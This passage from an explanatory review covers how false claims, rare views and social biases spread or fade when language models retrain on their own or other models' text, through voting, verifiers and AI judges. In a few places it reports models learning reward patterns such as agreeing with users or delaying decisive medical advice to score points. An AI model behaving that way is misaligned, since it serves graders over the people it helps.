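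Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, tested what happens to such claims when models' articles become source material for further articles. (The study of 17 grammatical features is a separate work by an author also called Liu.) The experiment used twelve facts, each paired with a false version that changed one detail. For example, a 2015 NASA briefing about Mars took place in Washington, and the false version moved it to Houston. Four models (Kimi-K2.6 and the Flash versions of Qwen3.8, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1) each ran a separate process for every fact:

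1. In each of five rounds, two writers using the same model each wrote an article of about 200 words for a general audience. The instructions did not ask them to check facts.
2. Each writer received twelve pieces of text. Six stated the false version, two stated the true one, and two gave shared background.
3. The remaining two places differed between conditions from the third round on. In one condition they held the two articles from the previous round. In the other they held outside material, three quarters of it false.

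The weights stayed fixed throughout. The table shows how many of the 96 final-round articles in each condition had each property, according to the main judge, GLM.

| Property of the article | Outside material | Earlier articles returned | Difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 (2.08 to 13.54) |
| Contains it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.17 (−4.17 to 11.46) |
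| Endorses it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 (−22.92 to 6.25) |
| Rejects it | 15 | 18 | +3.12 (−3.12 to 10.42) |
| Adopts the true version | 25 | 22 | −3.12 (−9.38 to 3.12) |

Returning the articles made false claims more common, but fewer articles endorsed them. For the Mars briefing, all eight final articles did not rule out Houston as a possible location, up from six, while the number endorsing it fell from two to none. The writers had turned a false statement into a report of a disagreement.

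Only the rise in complete false claims is statistically clear, since the interval for the change in endorsement includes zero. A second judge, Qwen, also counted more complete claims (84, up from 79) and fewer endorsements (9, down from 19). By the main judge's count, six of the seven additional false claims came from Kimi, and DeepSeek, against the overall trend, endorsed false claims more often when its articles returned. The totals are high partly because false accounts outnumbered true ones three to one in the constant supply, so 85 of 96 articles contained the false claim even when no earlier article returned.

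In the second condition, 96% of the final articles contained the false claim but only 15% endorsed it. Liu did not train a model on these articles, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would learn the claim as a fact, as a disputed report or not at all.

Differences between the tasks may explain why endorsement fell in Liu's study while certainty rose in the study by Belem and colleagues. Belem's models rewrote one sentence at a time, while Liu's had to combine conflicting sources, which is easy to do by reporting the conflict. The two effects could also occur in sequence. One model might write that most accounts name Houston, and another might paraphrase this as a plain statement that the briefing took place there. Neither study tested such a sequence.

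### Removing the false detail

Liu then tested whether editing the earlier articles would stop the error. The edit replaced the false detail with a vague phrase of the same length and left the rest unchanged. For example, "Place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". GLM and DeepSeek wrote new articles from both the edited and unedited versions.

Removing the detail made almost no difference. Across the twelve facts, 35 of 48 new articles stated the false claim without rejecting it when the detail stayed in, and 36 did when the edit removed it. A repeat gave 36 in both cases. After the edit to the Mars article, GLM still wrote "Most community posts place the event in Houston". The outside accounts still named the city, so GLM could take the name from them.

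This is a weak test of whether a detail in an earlier article matters. The edits changed only 28 of 60 earlier articles, counting those for three extra facts from the study's development stage, and the comparison includes the unchanged articles. Six other texts repeated the error, which also left little room for the edits to have an effect. In one of the extra cases, a false quotation, the edit reduced GLM's repetitions from two out of two to none in both samples. Editing might work much better if no outside texts supplied the error, but Liu did not test a closed chain.

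### A nonsense term in several models

One real error, the term "vegetative electron microscopy", has reached the weights of several models. It sounds like a laboratory method, but no such method exists. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two independent accidents. Software used to digitise two journal articles from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The term then appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real method, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

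Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the term by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as the most likely source of the term.

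The case shows that an error in training text can persist across models from different companies. Each model could have learned the error from the same web pages, so the case does not show that it spread from one model to another. Prompting a model with a passage from the original papers is also more likely to produce the term than asking about microscopy in general, so the test does not measure how often the models would use the term unprompted.

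People may have passed the error on as well. By April 2025 the term appeared in 22 papers, and Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn research, reported that investigators suspected machine-generated text in some of them. Among the publishers, Springer Nature retracted one paper, and MDPI corrected the term to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier first defended the term's use in a paper about bacterial cellulose, saying it was short for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, but later issued a correction.

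Snoswell and colleagues point out that if developers used a simple keyword filter to remove the term from future training data, they would also remove the articles that explain why the term is wrong.

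## When retraining corrects errors and when it entrenches them

A model can answer more accurately than the text it learned from. If 60% of the passages about an opera name the right composer and the other 40% name the same wrong one, a model that learns those proportions and always gives its most probable answer is right every time. Retraining therefore tends to correct an error when the truth is already the more common claim, or when a verifier favours the truth.

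### Majority votes and shared errors

Developers can exploit this by sampling several answers to a question and training the model on the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five samples is independently right with a probability of 60%. The majority is right if at least three samples are right, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

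If each sample is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five independent samples is right 32% of the time. If each new model learns the accuracy of the last vote and the vote is repeated, after three rounds an initial accuracy of 60% rises to 95% and one of 40% falls to 5%. Voting makes the most common answer more common, whether or not it is correct, as does sampling at a temperature below 1.

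Taking more samples makes the outcome more predictable, but it does not help when the wrong answer leads. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or an unlucky sample may have a different majority from the model's own. With m samples, each right with probability p, the chance of an unlucky sample is at most

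exp(−2m(p − 1/2)²)

When a question has two possible answers and each independent sample has a 60% chance of being correct, the probability that the majority of 501 samples is wrong is less than 1 in 20,000. If each sample has only a 40% chance, the probability that the majority is right is below the same bound, so the vote almost certainly selects the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues point out that a model generally cannot detect the second case without outside information, because a wrong majority can be just as large as a right one.

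Agreement among a model's answers is still, on average, a sign that they are right. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chance that the most common answer was right fell almost linearly as its number of votes fell. But *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that false majorities become much more common on harder questions. Training then rewards the false answer, which wins more votes in the next round. The study addresses this by giving more weight to answers that an outside tool confirms.

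Another remedy is to let several models vote, which works to the extent that their errors differ. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), five small models trained on the same multiplication problems with different random seeds varied widely in accuracy on harder problems, and voting made their labels more reliable.

Majority voting helps less when models have learned the same errors from the same web pages. Suppose that on 30% of questions every model gives the same false answer, and that on the rest each model is independently right six times out of seven. Each model is then right 60% of the time overall, and a vote of five is right about 68% of the time, the same as if all errors were independent. With more voters, the results differ. A vote of 101 models with independent errors would be right about 98% of the time, but with the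 shared errors a vote can't be right more than 70% of the time, however many models take part.

### Wrong labels that cancel out

Training on majority votes sometimes improves a model even on questions where its own majority was wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the way each reinforcement learning step adds up the weight changes from a whole batch of questions. They found that a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels therefore do little damage unless those in a batch push the weights in the same direction.

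To test this, they corrupted the labels of sampled solutions to maths problems. If a share ε of the labels flips at random, the expected update keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so flipping 30% leaves it 40% as large. They also flipped labels by a rule that marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table compares the resulting updates with the update from an answer key. A cosine of 1 means that the two updates have the same direction, though correcting for noise can push the estimate slightly above 1.

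| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Cosine with the answer key's update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

Training with majority votes improved the model less than training with the answer key, even though the votes' errors were almost as unrelated to one another as random ones. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers from a four-billion-parameter Qwen model had risen by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with the key. The accuracy of the majority of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with the key. Training with votes mostly taught the model to give its existing majority answer on the first attempt, though it also corrected the majority answer on 13 of 66 difficult problems where it was initially wrong.

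Studies disagree about which model should supply the votes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that training on votes from the current model, which changes as it trains, tends to collapse because it rewards agreement even when the answer is wrong. Votes collected once from the starting model kept training stable, with similar performance. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the starting model were nearly as accurate as those from the current model but moved the weights much less in the right direction. The runs in that second study were short, so votes from the current model may work better at first and become risky later.

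### Checking a fact is easier than recalling it

A model can also correct its own text if it is better at recognising false claims than at avoiding them when it writes. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. For example, a model may fail to name a country's capital but answer correctly when asked whether a particular city is the capital.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) measured how the gap between verifying and generating facts develops. They taught 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, to eight models with 3 to 14 billion weights. All the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. When they continued training the models on unrelated facts, the ability to generate the invented ones collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.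 The gap was not visible in the training error.

They also tested released models on real data. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When given scores to check, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it wrote 1,000 scores and filtered them at those rates, it would keep 400 right scores and 60 wrong ones, raising the share of right scores from 50% to 87%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the wrong scores in the test were altered versions of the right ones, and a model may be worse at spotting its own mistakes.

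Changes in the world weaken this kind of filter. After Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with an updated version, the models wrote only the new answer but accepted both versions as true. Similarly, with weekly music charts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were less likely to reject a song that had held the same rank in a neighbouring week than to reject another top-ten song. A filter based on such a model could keep outdated claims in the training text.

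A model from a second company is only a partly independent check. On stock market data, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as they would by chance.

Self-checking can still produce useful training text. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Lee and Liang had Qwen3 models answer maths, science and programming questions and check each answer in three ways, several times each. They kept only answers that passed every check. With eight candidate answers per question and five repetitions of each check, one round of training raised the four-billion-weight model's accuracy by 10.0 and 6.7 points on two maths competitions. Training on unfiltered programming answers made the model worse. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a small Gemma model also became better at checking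 its answers to logic puzzles after one round of such training, which would help the next round. Repeating a check removes answers that the model judges inconsistently, but it doesn't remove false answers that the model consistently judges correct.

### Training on claims that a model judges true

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested whether a model's own judgment of truth can improve longer texts. The experiment used three chat models with about seven billion parameters and covered biographies, plots and medical terms.

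1. The model wrote ten texts about each subject, such as a person or a film.
2. Another model split the texts into single claims.
3. A simple classifier, called a probe, read the first model's internal activity as it processed each claim and predicted whether the claim was true.
4. A third model joined the claims that passed into a new text. If none passed, a refusal replaced the text.
5. The first model trained on the results and then wrote about subjects it had not trained on.

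The table shows the percentage of claims in the new biographies that Wikipedia supported. All the training texts had similar numbers of claims.

| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Own text, random claims | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Own text, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Own text, claims that the probe accepts | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

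The probe produced the most accurate models even though the training text it selected was less accurate than the text checked against Wikipedia. It tended to select less detailed claims. It also needed some outside information, because the researchers trained it on claims labelled with the help of Wikipedia. For biographies, these claims came from texts on 250 people.

Much of the correction came from leaving claims out. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and its refusals rose from 1% to 29%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that false claims per request fell from about 44 to 2, while true claims fell from about 18 to 6. Random selection made texts similarly short but improved accuracy less, so the probe did select better claims. The study ran only one round, but in a self-training loop the next generation would learn from text with about a third as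 many true claims.

### Facts that are new to the model

True text from Wikipedia helped less than partly false text from the model itself. According to the study, this was because the Wikipedia text contained more facts that were new to the model, and learning them made it more likely to make claims about unfamiliar people. Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts can even damage a model's knowledge of old ones.

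How the new facts are distributed also matters. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They first taught a small Qwen model about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions. When every question about one attribute, such as the university, concerned unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Its accuracy on other attributes and on real facts also fell. The damage was smaller when some questions about the attribute still concerned familiar people.

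When answering, the fine-tuned model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. This suggests that it had learned the usual form of an answer about a university but not how to connect it to the right person. A small amount of familiar material late in training restored much of the lost accuracy.

Training a model on its own text avoids part of this problem because the model would make many of the same claims again. But sampling also produces unusual claims, such as a birthplace that the model gives in only one answer out of twenty. Training on such a claim is almost like teaching the model a new fact, and the claim may be false. Keeping only claims that the model makes consistently would remove most of these, but not errors that it makes consistently. Developers who want to teach a format rather than facts can also restrict which weights change. When Kaplan and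 colleagues updated only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, the model learned 1% of the new facts and answered 93% of the questions about old facts correctly. When they updated all the weights, it learned 95% of the new facts and answered 78% of the questions about old facts correctly.

### How accurate a verifier must be

Some corrections require a verifier because the right answer is among a model's outputs but the model does not rank it first. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices. For 60% of the matrices, at least one of the model's 50 most probable answers was accurate to within 1%, but its top-ranked answer was that accurate for only 19%.

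They also proved how good a verifier must be in a simplified setting. Let p be the share of wrong labels in the synthetic data, φ the probability that the verifier keeps a correct example, and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones after filtering if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Below this threshold, the next model agrees with the best possible classifier on every example, and above it, the model disagrees on every example. Without a filter, φ equals ψ and the threshold is 50%. A verifier that keeps 80% of correct examples and 12% of wrong ones, as GPT 5.4 did in the basketball test, raises the threshold to 87%.

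The theorem assumes unlimited data, two classes for which no rule does better than a straight boundary, and a verifier that decides on each example independently. In that setting, a wrong label has little effect because many similar examples contradict it. Isolated facts lack such examples. Other composers' birthplaces, for instance, do not help a model infer that a particular composer was born in Graz.

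Applying the same inequality to each fact separately shows the effect of a shared error. Suppose the composer was born in Graz, but 70% of the model's texts name Vienna, and the verifier accepts 90% of the texts that name Vienna and 30% of those that name Graz. The threshold is then only 25%, and filtering raises the share of texts that name Vienna from 70% to 87.5%. A verifier that is very accurate on average could still have this effect.

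A more capable model is not necessarily a better verifier. When Feng and colleagues filtered news summaries written by Llama 2, using Llama 2 itself to select them led to better results than using the stronger Llama 3.

### Where repeated verification leads

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) studies what happens when a model repeatedly generates data, a verifier filters it, and the model retrains on what remains. It uses linear regression, in which a model estimates the numbers that relate inputs to an output. The verifier has its own estimate of these numbers and rejects data points that are too far from what that estimate predicts. The loop receives no more real data after the first model.

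In the first rounds, filtering can bring the model closer to the truth because it removes some of the random error left by a small original sample. But the data that pass are, on average, closer to the verifier's estimate, so each round also moves the model toward it. Yi and colleagues proved that, apart from sampling noise, the expected squared distance between the model and the verifier's estimate shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round. If the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit, the noise disappears and the model converges to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence without changing the end point.

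Suppose a quantity's true value is 100 and a verifier estimates it at 104. Suppose also that there is no noise and that each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor first model: estimate | 90 | 97 | 100.5 | 102.3 | 103.1 | 104 |
| Poor first model: error | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
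| Good first model: estimate | 98 | 101 | 102.5 | 103.3 | 103.6 | 104 |
| Good first model: error | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4 |

Both models improve at first and end with an error of 4, which is better than where the poor model began but worse than where the good model began. A developer who stopped after one round would not see the later reversal.

A similar calculation works for competing claims. If each generation reproduces the filtered shares exactly, the odds of the right answer change by the same factor in every round:

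odds(t) = (φ/ψ)^t × odds(0)

If only 10% of the texts give the right answer, filtering with the basketball acceptance rates raises that share to 43% after one round and 83% after two, whereas a majority vote would eliminate the right answer. In the Vienna example, however, the verifier would reduce the share of texts that name Graz from 30% to 5% in two rounds. Voting thus favours the answer that is more common at the start, while repeated filtering favours the answer that the verifier accepts more often, as long as it still appears in the text.

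Experiments by Yi and colleagues support parts of the theory. In a regression simulation with a biased verifier, the estimates converged to the verifier's values over 60 rounds. With images of handwritten digits, good verifiers led to early gains and then a plateau, while weak ones led to an early plateau or a decline. They also retrained a language model with 135 million weights on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, keeping the one-eighth of the summaries that overlapped most with human ones. The model's score rose and then levelled off, whereas without a filter it stayed near its starting value. The verifier used the human summaries, so this experiment did not test a biased verifier. Word overlap with a human summary also does not directly measure whether a summary is accurate.

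### When an AI judge labels the answers

When no answer key exists, developers often use another language model as the verifier. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what a model learns from such a verifier. In 814 runs, they trained two models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 750 factual questions per run. The reward was 1 for an answer the verifier accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

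Isolated errors by the judge hardly affected answers to new questions. Yue and Vance built an artificial grader that accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary code with no meaningful pattern. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. The models had memorised the rewarded errors one by one, so the false answers can persist if the same questions return in every generation.

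Errors that followed a recognisable pattern did spread. A judge based on a Qwen model with nine billion weights was less confident about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, than about present-day ones. It still gave Rome a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but its strictest setting accepted only answers it rated above 98%, so it rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about former states in the training set. After training, the Llama model answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously answered correctly, none of which were in the training set.

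The table shows the Llama results for different graders. The score is the average over new questions, with 100 for a right answer, 50 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

| Grader | Score | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge | 84.2 | 0% |
| Majority vote of the untrained model | 82.9 | 11% |
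| Qwen judge, default setting | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied the judge's rejections at a milder setting and changed only the twelve verdicts on former states. Llama refused 5% of the new former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. It also refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its judges would have accepted. A vote among five judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to reject the same correct answers. Training on their joint verdicts removed 85% of the category in one model and 95% in the other.

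The information about these capitals was still in the models. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer to about 95% of the questions it had refused. The overall refusal rate was no higher than under a grader that was equally strict but rejected answers at random, so a developer who monitored only that rate and average accuracy would not have noticed the missing category.

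These results agree with Wilson and colleagues' comparison of random and rule-based label errors. A judge that occasionally misjudges unrelated facts mainly teaches errors about those facts, while one that consistently undervalues a kind of question, or prefers a kind of answer, teaches a rule that the model can apply elsewhere. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly argues that a student avoids some of a weaker teacher's mistakes, but that simple, highly rewarded patterns, such as agreeing with the user, are easy to learn.

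A model trained on a judge's scores can learn the judge's preferences about form at the expense of truth. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a medical model trained on scores from checklists. Judges that used checklists preferred the trained model, while judges without them rated its answers as less factually correct. In another case, the reward added up points for separate items, so a model could delay the decisive advice, such as calling an ambulance, and recover the points with extra suggestions. The article recommends that people also review a random sample of answers on which the judges agree, since they may share an error.

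### Tests over several generations

Few experiments follow AI judgment through more than one generation, and the ones below do not track which individual errors pass from a judge to its successor.

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge answers about images, using the model's own judgments as training data for four rounds. Its average score on two benchmarks improved by 10% in the first round and by about 3% in each later one. The share of generated data that it kept for training rose from 19% to 43%. The benchmark gains suggest that the model's judgment improved, whereas the larger share alone could mean only that it had become more consistent with itself. Four rounds may be too few to reach the plateau that Yi and colleagues predict.

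*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) examines reviews of scientific papers, which have no simple answer key. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on official conference reviews and then used to write new ones. These were mixed with the next year's official reviews at synthetic shares of 0%, 33%, 66% and 100%, and the chain was then extended by a further step. The official reviews may contain AI text, so even the 0% condition may not be purely human.

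An exact verifier makes progress easier to confirm. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), chains of models wrote their own tasks, and an interpreter, a program that runs code, supplied the correct results. Three chains, each tested on 889 items, together answered 0 items correctly at the start, then 103, 172 and 209 over three generations. The third generation gained 103 correct answers but lost 66 that the second had given. In an earlier loop without an exact verifier, most of the apparent gain disappeared when the researchers asked the questions in a neutral format, because the models had mainly adapted to the format of the loop's own tests.

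The most direct test of AI supervision would use each model trained by Yue and Vance to judge the next. The refusals might not spread further, because a model that refuses to name the capital of Yugoslavia still contains the answer and might accept "Belgrade" when another model gives it.

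## What happens to minority viewpoints and social bias

Minority viewpoints, like rare errors, appear in only a small share of the texts on a subject. Sampling and retraining respond to how often a claim appears, so they tend to remove both. Experiments on political lean and gender show that the text's balance can also shift in other ways, sometimes within a single round of retraining.

### Rare views and rare errors

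In the 1930s, most geologists rejected the theory of continental drift, which later proved right. Suppose that 2% of the period's texts supported the theory and another 2% gave the same wrong age for a rock formation. By the earlier formula for two competing answers, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would reduce both shares to about 0.4% after one generation and 0.04% after two. At a temperature of 1, both claims are equally likely to disappear by chance.

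Other patterns in the text help only a little in telling a rare truth from a rare error. Repetition is some evidence that a claim is a real minority view, because its supporters repeat it while independent writers often make different mistakes. But copied errors such as "vegetative electron microscopy" also recur. Telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the training loop, such as the sea-floor measurements that supported continental drift. Before those measurements, a verifier that accepted whatever most geologists believed would have discarded the theory along with the mistakes. Many minority views also concern values, and measurements can't settle who is right about those.

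Correct text can still disappear from a model's output. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) ran a self-training loop on logic expressions, whose correctness can be tested unambiguously. The models kept producing correct expressions, but the expressions became less varied, by an amount that depended on the share of synthetic data. Fresh data slowed the decline but did not stop it.

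A view can also be distorted without becoming rarer. Supporters of continental drift pointed to matching coastlines and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Text from later models might mention the theory just as often but leave out this evidence, or wrongly describe the theory as the belief that continents float on the sea. The text might also drop the argument and keep only a stereotype of the supporters as amateurs who ignore physics. Counting mentions would not detect any of these changes.

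### Political lean in senators' tweets

Kovač and colleagues, whose experiments on tweets and Reddit posts showed how the human text affects later losses, also tested whether it affects political drift. They used 94,878 tweets that US senators wrote in 2021. The language model Llama-3.3-70B scored each tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), with 50 as neutral and −1 for nonpolitical tweets. The researchers split the tweets into left-wing and right-wing sets and mixed them in five proportions, from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. They then ran chains of 20 generations on each mixture, as in their other experiments.

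The average political lean moved towards neutral when the human tweets were far to the left or far to the right. When the human tweets were moderately left-wing, the generated tweets ended up further left. When the human tweets were moderately right-wing, the generated tweets ended up on the left.

These three results sound contradictory, but a single attractor slightly to the left of neutral would produce all of them. Suppose that a chain moves the average score halfway towards 44:

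| Average of the human tweets | Average after the chain | Effect on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | shrinks |
| 47 | 45.5 | grows |
| 53 | 48.5 | reverses |
| 80 | 62 | shrinks |

The numbers are invented, but the explanation fits a further analysis by Kovač and colleagues. When they left out the neutral tweets, the point where the lean changed least was further to the left. They suggest that two tendencies act together, one towards neutral text and one towards the left. Chains that used the same base model throughout behaved similarly, though the leftward pull was slightly stronger with Falcon3-1B and slightly weaker with Llama-3.2-1B.

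An average cannot show whether a view has become rarer. A collection split equally between scores of 0 and 100 has the same average as one in which every tweet scores 50. Kovač and colleagues therefore also counted the tweets in eight ranges of the scale. The shares of extreme left-wing and right-wing tweets tended to fall and the share of neutral tweets rose, while the moderate ranges stayed about the same. The share of non-political tweets rose only slightly, so the models mostly kept to politics but took fewer strong positions.

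The sampling rule may have contributed to the loss of extremes. It used a high temperature of 1.5 but also discarded every token less than a fifth as probable as the most probable one, and unusual political statements often depend on such tokens.

### What a model judge may distort

The same judge scored both the human tweets and the generated ones, and its scores for the human tweets determined the mixtures. Kovač and colleagues compared the judge's ratings of text quality with human ratings, but they report no such check for its ratings of political lean.

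A model may not be neutral when it scores other people's tweets. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, had nine language models write 56,700 news articles from descriptions of human ones. They found consistent political bias in the models trained to follow instructions, and also found bias when models classified articles. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) gave a political questionnaire to seven models, including Llama-3.1, in 14 languages. The larger models leaned more towards the libertarian left. A model's questionnaire answers do not determine how it scores tweets, but they make skewed scoring plausible.

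A skewed scale would affect some results more than others. If the judge scored every tweet six points too far to the left, the true position of the attractor at 44 in the table would be 50. All the chains would then have become more moderate, and the growth and reversal of bias would be artefacts. If the judge scored mildly left-wing statements as neutral, the real drift to the left would be larger than reported. A constant error of either kind could not make the extreme tweets decline over the generations, so that result is more secure.

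A tweet with a score of 50 may present both sides of a dispute, take a centrist position, or take no position at all, such as one thanking the fire service. The share of tweets scoring exactly 50 rose steadily, but the scores alone cannot show whether the models wrote more centrist arguments or more empty phrases.

### The share of left-leaning news articles

No published study seems to track the share of texts stating a particular minority opinion over several generations. The closest is *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then continued the title and each 64-token block of every article, and the joined continuations replaced the previous training set. This was repeated for ten rounds of synthetic training. A separate classifier, trained on other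 articles with the same outlet ratings, labelled the results.

Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 47.9% of GPT-2's articles as centrist and 46.8% as right-leaning, leaving about 5% left-leaning. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, and over the synthetic rounds it peaked at 67.6% in generation 6. The centrist share fell to roughly 35% after the human training and stayed near that level. By subtraction, left-leaning articles made up about 11% of the output after the human training and had almost vanished by generation 6.

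A third of the human articles were left-leaning, so most of the loss of left-leaning articles came before any synthetic training. A return to what GPT-2 had learned in pre-training could explain why their share then fell again, but not why the right-leaning share rose far above its original level. The study generated text without random sampling, which may have amplified whatever was already more common.

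One left-leaning article shows how a view can be distorted. The original described Donald Trump as caught between past promises on immigration and supporters who might not accept a retreat. In generation 0, "illegal immigrants" replaced "undocumented immigrants", and the political dilemma disappeared. By generation 4, the text praised "a man of action" and attributed an order suspending the entry of refugees to Barack Obama. The classifier gave this version a 99.5% probability of being right-leaning.

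The text also broke down, which makes the later labels unreliable. By generation 10, the article mostly repeated "the president", yet the classifier still rated it 58% likely to be right-leaning. Perplexity fell over the generations even as the text became less coherent.

Keeping 10% of the human articles in each round reduced the right-leaning share in generation 10 to 41.9%, and accumulation reduced it to 42.7%. Both methods also prevented most of the breakdown. Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that growing bias and declining quality have different causes. In a second experiment, they trained the first model only on centrist articles. Keeping 10% of these preserved the quality of the text, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%.

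The rise in the share of centrist articles is weak evidence of growing bias. A model that copied its human training text perfectly would have written only centrist articles, so the later models came closer to the human text. The experiment does show that old human text cannot restore a view missing from that text.

### Gender gaps in biographies

A stereotype can grow even if the number of texts about a group stays the same. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin tested this in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion weights, and real biographies of people in 28 professions. They used 27,752 biographies, the same number from each profession, but did not balance the genders. In the test data, about nine in ten nurses are women and nine in ten rappers are men.

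The model was trained first on the human biographies, then for five rounds on biographies it had generated, using one of two methods. For seeded text, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography. Those tokens stayed in the training text, so on average about half of each biography was synthetic. For few-shot text, the model was given three human biographies from a profession and generated a new one. Seeded text often fixes the person's gender with a name or pronoun at the start, whereas in few-shot text the model determines the gender.

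To measure bias, they gave the model a human biography it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a fixed alternative. For each profession, they subtracted the percentage of women it classified correctly from the percentage of men. The overall gap is

gap = √(average of (men correct − women correct)² over the 28 professions)

Squaring gives large differences more weight. A difference of 50 points in one profession and none in the others would produce a gap of 9.4.

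The table gives this gap, followed by the percentage of correct answers on the MMLU exam, where guessing scores 25%. Round 0, which all the chains share, is training on human text. The last row is a control that trained on the human biographies again in every round.

| Training | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, seeded | 13.2 / 42.1 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 19.4 / 32.1 |
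| Continuation, few-shot | 13.2 / 42.1 | 16.4 / 40.6 | 18.8 / 38.8 | 15.6 / 29.2 | 13.9 / 26.9 | 13.5 / 24.6 |
| Restart, seeded | 13.2 / 42.1 | 17.5 / 42.2 | 17.4 / 40.3 | 14.2 / 39.9 | 18.3 / 39.3 | 17.9 / 39.1 |
| Restart, few-shot | 13.2 / 42.1 | 16.4 / 41.5 | 16.4 / 40.7 | 18.2 / 39.8 | 19.7 / 39.4 | 18.9 / 37.3 |
| Human text only | 13.2 / 42.1 | 12.6 / 40.3 | 11.3 / 38.2 | 12.4 / 36.3 | 12.6 / 34.6 | – |

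All 20 gaps after synthetic training are larger than any in the control. Proskurina and colleagues report no repeated runs, and single values may be off by several points, since the third row falls to 14.2 and then returns to 18.3. The overall difference from the control is still hard to attribute to chance.

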